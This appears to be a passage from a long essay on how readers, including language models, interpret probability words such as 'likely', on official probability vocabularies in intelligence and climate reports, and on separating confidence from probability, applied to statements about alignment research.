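Seeing a probability word in context may not make readers agree more about what it means. In an experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom, which Budescu and Wallsten also describe, political forecasters translated 14 terms into numbers, first in isolation and then inside paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. They disagreed more about most of the terms when they read them in the paragraphs. Wark also tested some of his expressions in sentences from intelligence documents, and the most frequent answers moved by no more than ten points. These results are compatible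 because context can make readers' answers vary more without changing the most common answer much.

Beyth-Marom thought readers might be adding their own judgments about the events, and there is good evidence that they do this with base rates, meaning how common an event is in general. People take "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October. In one experiment with nine terms, readers took the same term to mean a probability that averaged more than 11 percentage points higher for common events than for rare ones. The difference was larger for words like "likely" and "possible" than for those like "improbable". Even weather forecasters, whose employer allows "chance" only for a 30 to 50% probability of rain, interpreted the word differently for different medical events. On average, they took it to mean 39% when the event was a twisted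 ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it was a flu shot having life-threatening effects.

How people interpret probability words also depends on the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, people think "even chance" fits 50% best. With four, they think it fits about 25% best, and they also accept strong words for lower probabilities. A group that claims "a good chance" of having the approach that solves alignment might mean 70%, or 20% if it is comparing its agenda with dozens of rivals.

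It is harder to tell how an event's severity affects what people mean by probability words. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, gave 152 science undergraduates one of four short questionnaires. Half of the students played a television forecaster who believed there was a 10% chance of an event, which was either a devastating hurricane or some early snow flurries. They tended to choose stronger phrases to describe the chance of the hurricane. The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. The most common answer was 1 to 10% for the hurricane and 10 to 33% for the snow.

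So the forecasters exaggerated the more serious danger, and the viewers discounted the warning as if they expected this. If the two adjustments are about equal, the viewers end up with roughly the probability the forecasters had in mind. But the viewers may also have thought that a hurricane was rarer than snow flurries, which would make their discounting partly another base-rate effect.

Elke Weber and Denis Hilton tried to separate the effect of a medical condition's severity from that of its frequency by telling participants that various conditions were equally common. According to Patt and Schrag's summary, participants then took the doctor's words to mean a higher probability as severity increased, but their estimates started to fall once the condition became life-threatening. In another study, cancer patients interpreted probability words in much the same way whether the side effect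 of a transfusion was illness or death. It seems safe to say that severity can affect how people read these words, but not that it always raises or always lowers their estimates.

How readers interpret a probability word may also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. French children and teenagers gave the same expressions higher values when the sentence was about passing at school than when it was about failing. In two lottery experiments, most participants also took a word to mean a higher probability when it described a gain.

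Readers' prior opinions can even affect how they interpret a number. In an experiment by Windschitl and Weber, participants learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta described this chance in stronger terms than those who thought it was Honolulu, and they later remembered the number as higher. The 30% should mean the same in both cities, since whoever calculated it had presumably taken the location into account, but the participants seem to have counted the location a second time.

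Readers also tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than writers intend. This generally happened in an experiment where a forecaster described a spinner in words and a bidder used the description to bid on a gamble. Membership functions, which show how well a word fits each probability, follow the same pattern and are also broader for words that somebody else has chosen. About half the time, the bidder agreed that the forecaster's phrase was the best of those used for that probability. Still, a writer who uses words to convey near certainty should expect readers to infer somewhat less certainty than intended.

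### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two expressions can suggest similar probabilities and still direct attention to opposite possibilities, a property that psychologists call directionality. "There is a small chance that the probe will catch a deceptive model" makes the reader think about the probe succeeding. "It is unlikely that the probe will catch a deceptive model" makes her think about it failing. Either sentence could describe a 15% probability. Teigen argues that such expressions can be more informative than numbers, because they also convey something about the writer's attitude and intentions. This seems right, but the writer may not have meant to convey anything of the kind. (Whether direction changes what people decide is a separate question.)

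Negative expressions can also be very vague. One study that Teigen cites found that people translated "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%. Opposite expressions are not symmetric around 50%. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz) found that positive expressions such as "likely" were mostly closer to 50% than their negatives. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses human averages from Mosteller and Youtz, in which "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100.

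The implied chance that a research agenda will succeed can therefore depend on whether the agenda is described in terms of success or failure. If readers take "likely" to mean 70% and "unlikely" to mean 15%, for a total of 85, then "likely to succeed" implies a 70% chance of success and "unlikely to fail" implies an 85% chance. Changing the wording raises the implied chance of success by 15 percentage points without any new evidence.

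### Language models as readers

Language models now read and summarise proposals, so how they interpret probability words matters too. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) had GPT-2, an early model, choose between a correct and an incorrect probability word in simple reasoning problems. It did no better than chance, while people scored 97%.

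Tang and colleagues compared how later models and 123 survey respondents interpreted probability expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, but the medians matched for "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" also differed by 65 points between English and Chinese.

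Petridis and colleagues published the broadest comparison in August 2026. They gave 19 models 11 expressions, one at a time and without context, and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher values than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people.

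The upward shift may be slightly larger for negative words like "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. Either way, if a model writes that a failure is "unlikely", a human reader will tend to give the failure a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

The researchers also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a phrase, and then asking separately what number that phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, while four of the smaller models missed by more than 26 points, a larger error than if they had answered 50 every time. None of the 19 models tested is among the strongest available in December 2026, and larger models generally did better, so the newest ones may well be more consistent.

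Requiring an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It occasionally led to nonsensical answers. When one small model had to explain its number for "almost certain", it estimated how often the exact wording of the question would occur in ordinary text, and answered 1.

A model that consistently converts "likely" to 75% could still mislead a funder, because one applicant may have meant 60% and another 90%. Asking the model again will not reveal the problem. The model's assessment of the research may also skew its figures. Earlier work cited by Petridis and colleagues found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they rate the statement it is attached to as true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. A model that rates interpretability research as unpromising might therefore understate the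 confidence of the people who do it.

### What probably carries over to alignment

Applying these effects to statements about alignment is an inference, but the base-rate effect should be among the strongest. Readers have to supply their own estimates because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, or of alignment agendas preventing one. Even experts' estimates differ enormously. If readers combine the writer's word with what they already believe, "likely to reduce catastrophic risk" should produce more disagreement than "likely to rain". Since base rates affect how readers interpret high and neutral words more than low ones, readers will probably disagree more about what "likely" means in an agenda's claim that it will work than about what "unlikely" means in a critic's claim that it won't. The malaria experiment suggests that giving a number would reduce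 this problem but not remove it.

The severity of the outcome probably also affects how readers interpret these words, but the direction is unclear. Readers who expect alignment groups to exaggerate might discount their warnings, as the students did with the hurricane. But extinction is far more severe than any outcome in these experiments, and even the results for fatal illnesses conflict. The gap between writers and readers supports a firmer prediction. If it applies to Anthropic's ratings, people will take "very low" to mean a higher risk than the company intends, unless they discount the rating because the outcome is so severe.

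Alignment researchers and funders are probably more used to probabilities than the students in many of these experiments, and might therefore agree more on what the words mean. But Wark's respondents wrote or read intelligence estimates for a living, and only about half of them came within ten percentage points of the usual answer for "possibly".

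## Do official vocabularies for probability make readers agree?

A fixed vocabulary is an official list that gives each probability word a numerical range. "Likely", for example, might mean 55 to 80%. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have issued such lists to try to get readers to agree on what the words mean. The lists help only a little when readers have to look them up, but much more when the writer puts the range next to the word.

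### The "serious possibility" of 1951

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), traces his list of probability terms to a misunderstanding. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which he helped to found, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

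Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. This shook him more than the confusion at the State Department did. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the members had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too. A committee that settles on a vague phrase can skip an argument it ought to have, and Anthropic's staff may have done so with "at least plausible".

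Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of words for expressing probability. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to them, but decided that the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and kept only five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. Taken literally, these ranges leave no word for a probability of 15%.

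They also made a rule that analysts should use "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and should never put an adjective in front of it. The rule would have excluded "serious possibility".

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table and pasted it on their walls. Others laughed at it, and some had reasoned objections. Kent called these objectors "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets also thought that phrases like "may well" conveyed something useful when the evidence could not support "probably". Their best argument was that if as many poets read estimates as write them, much of the audience will miss a careful choice of words. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it.

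The table never appeared in every estimate, partly because writers kept adding synonyms. Early on, they began using "we believe" to mean "probable", although barely half of the analysts in Wark's survey agreed on what "believe" meant. The table was also hard to enforce. Kent asks who was going to tell the head of the CIA, chairing the final meeting, that the revision he had just written was not allowed.

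### The 1976 trial of printed percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, took up the table more willingly and at one time printed it inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 it began a trial of printing percentages in some of its reports. Each percentage gave the probability that a judgment was correct, while a letter, A, B or C, gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the trial, takes its title from a remark by a DIA director, who thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could be more precise too.

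At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers what they thought, and only 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which increased their confidence in the judgments, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. In July 1976 the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in its short notices. The reply rate was low, though, and readers who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured only whether readers found the percentages useful, not whether they understood the forecasts better or whether the forecasts were any good.

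The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but he thinks the departure of its sponsors was among the most important causes. The deputy secretary of defense who had pressed for numbers left in January 1977, and the agency's director left seven months later. The next director had already doubted that "it could be done or would be useful". Analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was. One of them, Don Mathis, also blamed poor training and the failure to track which judgments proved correct.

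Demand for an official vocabulary also seemed weak. An April 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found little concern about the usual "probably" and "likely", even though these words admittedly meant different things to different readers. That is a weak defence of the words, because readers under the illusion of communication don't complain about misunderstandings they haven't noticed.

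### Four official scales

American intelligence analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. When analysts express a likelihood in words, they must use one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
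| 1-5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5-20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20-45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45-55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55-80% | likely | probable |
| 80-95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95-99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts who mix the two sets must add a note saying that the terms are equivalent. Analysts must also not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Neighbouring bands share an end point, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", though this hardly matters in practice. The list's lack of words for probabilities below 1% or above 99% matters more.

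The British equivalent is the probability yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). It also has seven bands, but with gaps between them. "Realistic possibility" covers about 40% to just under 50%. The next band, "likely", covers about 55 to 75%, and "highly likely" starts at about 80%. An analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even therefore has no term for it, although the boundaries are approximate. "Realistic possibility" is also an unfortunate choice because it is very close to the phrase that started Kent's campaign.

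NATO's scale has only five levels. In the 2016 version, "likely" means 60 to 90% (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for anything above 66% in its scale as of the 2007 report (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*). The middle levels of the four scales are shown below.

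| Scale | "Unlikely" | Middle term | "Likely" | Next term up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 203 | 20-45% | roughly even chance, 45-55% | 55-80% | very likely, 80-95% |
| UK yardstick | about 25-35% | realistic possibility, about 40% to under 50% | about 55-75% | highly likely, about 80-90% |
| NATO (2016) | 10-40% | even chance, 40-60% | 60-90% | highly likely, over 90% |
| IPCC | under 33% | about as likely as not, 33-66% | over 66% | very likely, over 90% |

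An event given a 58% chance is "likely" on the American and British scales, an "even chance" on NATO's and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. At 85%, it is "likely" on the NATO and IPCC scales, but the American and British scales use a stronger term. All four scales use "likely" only between 66% and about 75%.

The IPCC's bands are also nested. A 95% chance is both "very likely" (over 90%) and "likely" (over 66%), but a reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that the panel intends the wider meaning and that this is not intuitive.

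The scales also differ at the bottom, where many statements about catastrophic risk belong. The leader of the detector group gave her agenda a 2% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is "almost no chance" under the American Directive 203, a "remote chance" in Britain, "highly unlikely" at NATO and "very unlikely" for the IPCC. "Almost no chance" sounds like a reason to reject the application, however large the benefit. If Anthropic's "very low" meant a probability of one in a thousand, Directive 203 would have no term for it. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%, but that covers both one in two hundred and one in a million.

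### A key elsewhere, a range beside the word, or a range alone

Psychologists have tested these scales by showing readers sentences from official reports, asking what probability the writer had in mind, and counting how often their best estimates fall inside the official range.

Budescu and colleagues recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois and gave them 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one describing more frequent heat waves as "very likely". One group saw only the sentences. Another saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

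With ranges in the text, 59% of best estimates were consistent with the official meanings, compared with 47% across the two groups without them. Having the table available helped only slightly. The whole range of probabilities a reader thought a term could cover fitted the official meaning 19% of the time among readers with the table and 13% among those without it.

Readers' mistakes were mostly towards 50%. Without numbers in the text, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, although the IPCC meant less than 10%. The median for "unlikely" was also 33%, so adding "very" apparently made no difference. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. With a range in the text, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which was still too high.

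The wording of the test sentences may have caused some of the confusion about the low terms. The researchers had rewritten several sentences to get enough examples, and one said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Half of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative like this. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording impaired people's judgments. Readers of ordinary prose might therefore do somewhat better, although the negative wording would not explain the errors about "very likely".

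Later experiments found the same pattern with other readers and scales. The figures below are the percentages of best estimates that fell inside the official range. A dash means the experiment did not include that condition.

| Experiment | Scale | Words only | Key elsewhere | Range beside the word | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% | – |
| 24 countries, 2014 | IPCC | – | 27% | 40% | – |
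| Mostly Australians, 2019 | Directive 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% | – |
| United States and Canada, 2021 | NATO | – | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The first two rows are follow-ups by Budescu and his collaborators. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the larger one, which collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers interpreted the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the range in the sentence helped consistently across countries and made readers of different languages agree more with one another.

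The levels in different rows are not comparable, because some scales use wider ranges, which are easier to match. "Very likely" covers 10 points on the IPCC's scale and 15 under Directive 203. Readers who saw the range in the sentence always did better than readers who had a separate key, by between 11 and 29 points. In 2012, readers with the key did no better than readers given neither, and in 2019 they did only 5 points better.

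One reason is that people often don't look up what the words mean. In the 2014 study, participants opened the link to the table about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues tried to make the definitions easier to check. They divided 924 people into four groups and gave them eight statements from American intelligence reports. One group had no key, one had a link to the table, one could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and one had the range in brackets in the text. Fewer than half of the link group ever clicked on it, and those who did clicked for only two of the eight statements on average. Fewer than half of the mouse-over group reported using that feature, even though the instructions had mentioned it.

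Wintle and colleagues also compared the whole range each reader gave with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" covers 1 to 15%, and the directive's range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no key, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with brackets. Among people who had used the link at least once, it was only 44%.

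Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 people the NATO probability scale, in most cases with its numerical ranges. Each person then read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The forecast used "likely" or "unlikely" alone, the word with its range, or the range alone. When it used the word alone, 40% of best estimates fell inside the range the reader had just seen, and the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. When it included the range, 69% of estimates fell inside it, and adding the word made no difference.

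The 40% may be too low because the forecast said that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and readers given no other number may have based their answer on "half". More than a third of the people who saw only the word answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% and 6% in the other two groups. But the word alone still produced less agreement after Mandel and Irwin excluded these people, so the forecast's wording cannot fully explain the result.

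The test is also easy for readers who are shown the range, since they only have to copy a number from it, but about three in ten still gave an estimate outside it. These results show that most readers notice a range in the sentence, but not that they believe the forecast or use it well.

None of these experiments tested a single figure such as "75%"; the number-only group in 2021 saw a range 30 points wide. A single figure would presumably leave less room for misreading, though Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may take it as exact, as a minimum or as a rough value. They would use numbers without words. Besides their own results, they cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment, in which people saw either "up to 1 in 10" or the same figure with a word such as "common". People overestimated the risks in both formats, but far more when the word was included.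 This is a good reason to avoid a word whose everyday meaning conflicts with the number. It is a weaker reason to avoid "likely" beside 55 to 80%, and adding the word did no measurable harm in the 2021 experiment.

### Lists built from readers' own usage

Perhaps the official lists do badly because committees choose ranges that don't match how people use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built lists from readers' usage instead. They asked Americans what four of the IPCC's terms meant to them, and set the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the probability where both fitted equally well on average. When they tested the new ranges on British and Australian readers, between 41% and 50% of the readers' estimates fell inside them, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's ranges.

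Part of this improvement comes from using wider ranges. "Very likely" starts at 75% on the best of the new lists and at 90% on the IPCC's, so the new range is two and a half times as wide. A list with only two terms, one for each half of the scale, would probably score higher still but give readers almost no information. The new list also defines "likely" as 40 to 75%, which reflects how people answered but would let a writer call an event likely while thinking it probably won't happen.

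Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with professionals. They built a list of terms and probability ranges from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' judgments fell inside the new ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the list British Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most terms, their judgments were closer to the American list than to the Defence Intelligence one. The samples are small, but working with an official vocabulary does not seem to guarantee that analysts interpret its terms as defined.

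The Canadian analysts also made almost no distinction between "very likely" and "almost certainly". The probabilities that fitted these terms best averaged 83% and 84%, although Directive 203 gives them separate bands. If an analyst writes "almost certainly" to mean 97%, readers will probably not understand that without the number.

### Discipline for writers

A defender of fixed vocabularies can reply that they are for writers as much as for readers. The UK government argues that the yardstick keeps analysts from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hint at a judgment without making one. A similar rule would have excluded the repeated "can" in many of the theories of change in Arb Research's review. This argument seems right, though none of the experiments tests it, because they all measured readers. The members of Kent's board would have discovered their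 disagreement at once if they had been made to choose between "unlikely" and "very likely", but choosing a number would have revealed it just as well.

A shared list also makes review possible. ODNI requires agencies to evaluate their own reports, and notes that clear meaning "permits assessment for accuracy". Suppose an alignment group calls 20 claims "likely", using the American range. If 13 come true, the rate is 65%, which is within the range. If only 8 do, the group was probably overconfident. However, reviewers can't use this check to distinguish a group that believed 57% each time from one that believed 78%. They need the group's numerical probabilities to do that and to calculate a Brier score.

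The other official reason for using words is that numbers look too exact. The UK government prefers "likely" to "55%" because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. This is a fair objection to "63.2%", but a range of 55 to 80% does not suggest much precision. A range is also short enough not to spoil the prose. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, the director, Alan Barnes, had analysts put a number out of ten beside each probability word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, for much the same reason as the DIA's analysts had, but Barnes reported that they got used to it and that people paid more attention to the judgments.

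Even Mandel and Irwin, severe critics of fixed vocabularies, allow that a list may be better than nothing where ease of writing matters more than transparency, because it can steer writers away from the vaguest terms. But a list can also steer writers towards vague terms, as with "realistic possibility". The experiments may slightly understate how well the lists work, because most participants were members of the public who had just seen the scale for the first time, and an official who reads intelligence reports every week might learn it. But if trained analysts don't reliably share their own organisation's meanings, it would be optimistic to expect occasional readers to.

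### No authority and no training in alignment

Intelligence agencies can at least order their analysts to use a list of probability terms. Under ODNI's directive, each agency head must have analysts trained in the standards every year, review the agency's reports against those standards, and report the results annually. In Britain, PHIA, the office responsible for the yardstick, leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. It expects them to explain any probability terms they use that are not on the yardstick.

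Alignment research has no such office. A company could impose a scale on its own risk reports, and a funder could impose one on its applicants, but nobody could impose a single scale on companies, applicants and the forums where much of the field publishes. The readers include journalists and officials who may look at one document a year and will never attend a training session. They are in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, but they aren't paid to read carefully.

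Egg Syntax, a pseudonymous researcher, suggested in *AIS terminology proposal* (2024) that people working on AI safety should adopt standard terms, as climate scientists had, especially in position papers and writing for the public. Standard terms would be better than undefined ones, but the climate panel's scale has overlapping bands, and the public misreads it badly even with the table to hand. An AI company's report may also have readers in Washington and London who already work with different official meanings of "likely". Replying to a comment on the proposal, Egg Syntax agreed that "more often than not (> 50%)" it is best just to give the numbers. As the brackets in that remark show, a numerical range takes little space to add, and readers can understand it without a shared official scale.

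Printing a word's official range beside it can mislead readers. If the detector group writes that the technical claim is "likely (55-80%)", a reader may think the group is unsure where in that range the probability lies, when its leader would say 75%. Mandel and Irwin warn that readers can confuse a range that defines a word with one that expresses uncertainty about a particular forecast. Budescu and colleagues suggest letting writers narrow the range within the official band, as in "likely (70-80%)". In their experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside "very likely" gave ranges of their own that were 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the official range, which suggests that readers notice the difference.

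Budescu and colleagues also advise writers to define the event before giving its probability. For example, the IPCC called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely. Readers could agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. Similarly, a numerical range beside "likely" is little help to a funder who can't tell which of an agenda's claims it refers to.

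## How does confidence in a judgement differ from its probability?

A numerical range beside "likely" shows a funder how probable the writer thinks a claim is, but not the writer's analytic confidence, meaning how good the grounds for that judgement are. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a shuffled pack of cards. The chance of drawing a black card is one in two, a diamond one in four and an ace one in thirteen. These probabilities differ a lot, but the grounds for them are equally good. The grounds can also differ when the probability is the same. A political analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have a rigorous study showing that the race is even, or may not have looked into it at all.

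"We have low confidence that this works" is therefore ambiguous. In everyday English, it means that the thing probably won't work. In an intelligence report, "we assess with low confidence that this works" means that the analysts think it does work but have weak evidence. If the leader of the detector group writes that she has low confidence that developers will adopt her probe, she might mean a 20% chance, based on a year of talking to developers, or a 60% chance, based on one friendly conversation. A funder who knew she meant 20% might look for another agenda, while one who knew she meant 60% might call a few developers before deciding.

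### Confidence levels in American intelligence

ODNI tries to prevent confusion between confidence and likelihood by keeping them in separate sentences. Analysts can write that an invasion is likely, then say in a new sentence that they have moderate confidence in this judgement, and why.

Even so, agencies have applied confidence levels inconsistently. ODNI (2024) released a paper on the problem from the National Intelligence University, with information up to April 2019. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to give confidence levels but didn't define them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but used different criteria. They all looked mainly at source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 an ODNI deputy director, Robert Cardillo, ordered separate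 statements of probability and confidence in the President's Daily Brief. ODNI added this requirement to the directive in 2015, but the confusion continued. The current directive lists factors that confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but doesn't define the difference between "moderate" and "low".

The university's researchers also noticed that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. Readers would learn little from a label used that often. The researchers suggested four options: better guidance, a more rigorous definition, a replacement for confidence levels, or doing nothing.

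Analysts can define confidence correctly and still use it to mean probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, examined a 2007 American estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. The analysts explained in the opening pages that confidence referred to the quality of the information. In the key judgements, they then used the word 19 times to convey probability, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgement. For example, they had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask whether this put the chance of an active programme nearer 20% or 60%.

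### Evidence and agreement at the IPCC

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Authors use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the ratings into a level, but confidence should rise with both, and authors have to explain in the text how they reached it. Under the guidance, confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared by the organisers for a workshop in February, still describes confidence in terms of evidence and agreement.

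In most cases, the panel's authors give either a confidence level or a likelihood. They should give a likelihood for an event only if their confidence is high or very high, so "likely" on its own implies at least high confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. If one finding depends on another, they should assess the two separately.

Under these rules, the detector group could give a probability that its probe will pass a test next year. For the scaling claim, that the probe will work on far more capable systems, the group might report only "limited evidence, low agreement". This is honest, but a funder still has to decide, and she will act on some probability when she does. The group's estimate would probably be a better starting point than her own guess.

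Even experts who contribute to IPCC reports don't keep the confidence and likelihood scales separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked such experts what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely". When "likely" came with "high confidence", 50% of their ranges fell inside the IPCC's official range, compared with only 18% when it came with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Medium confidence made the ranges wider and moved both ends towards 50%.

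These experts may have been discounting the same weakness twice. An author who would have said 90% with better evidence might say 70% because the evidence is thin, and add "medium confidence" to explain the lower number. A reader who lowers the 70% to 60% because of that label has misunderstood the author, whose 70% already allows for the thin evidence.

### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman, a political scientist, and Zeckhauser, an economist, think "confidence" combines three properties that writers should report separately.

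Reliability of the available evidence is how far a judgement rests on evidence about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. A doctor might tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because few people have it. After many tests, he might give her the same probability based on much more reliable evidence.

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he told Bush that the judgement was low-confidence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University regard it as nonsensical to call an invasion "almost certain" with low confidence, which is a similar combination. But Hayden's judgement makes sense if background knowledge can justify near-certainty without much direct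 evidence, as it does for the doctor.

The range of reasonable opinion is how far apart informed people's estimates could sensibly be. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. For example, climate scientists run rigorous simulations but still get substantially different results from different models.

Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might change with further study, given the time and money available. In autumn 2010, American officials could still try new ways to find out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. By the following spring they had run out of practical options, and waiting increased the risk that the people inside would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed between those dates, and that it decided the timing of the raid.

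The range of reasonable opinion, reliability and responsiveness can all be expressed mathematically. An analyst could weight every probability from 0% to 100% by how plausible it is as the right estimate from the evidence. The spread of the weights is the range of reasonable opinion. Reliability depends on how much the weights still reflect her initial views. To express responsiveness, she would instead weight the estimates she might hold later.

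Someone who has to make a decision today needs only a weighted average of the plausible probabilities. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) gives the example of an analyst who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible. She should say 60%, or 67% if she finds the higher figure twice as credible. President Obama's advisers gave him estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad, including 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%. These average 69%, but he concluded that the chances were about even.

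Greater uncertainty can also raise an average estimate. If a company thought a risk was 0.5% and now finds 0.1% and 5% equally plausible, its average has risen to about 2.6%. A similar change could justify Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" on grounds of greater uncertainty, but readers can't tell without the numbers.

The average of several estimates can be badly wrong if they rest on different evidence. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start by giving a war a 5% chance. One learns that a country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, an analyst who knew both should say about 84%. A panel of grant reviewers should therefore share what they know before anyone averages their scores.

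Many people would still rather bet on known odds than on an estimate with the same average but less evidence behind it. Most decision theorists consider this a mistake. But there are good reasons to require reliable evidence before harming somebody, which is why a jury shouldn't convict a defendant because of a stereotype, however sure the jurors feel. Bush similarly thought that low confidence made a strike on Syria hard to justify. This argument applies much less to research grants, unless the research could itself do harm. A funder who turned down every agenda with little evidence would turn down most new ideas.

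### The National War College experiment

In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals on a mid-career course at the National War College to test whether these distinctions affect decisions. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their estimate.

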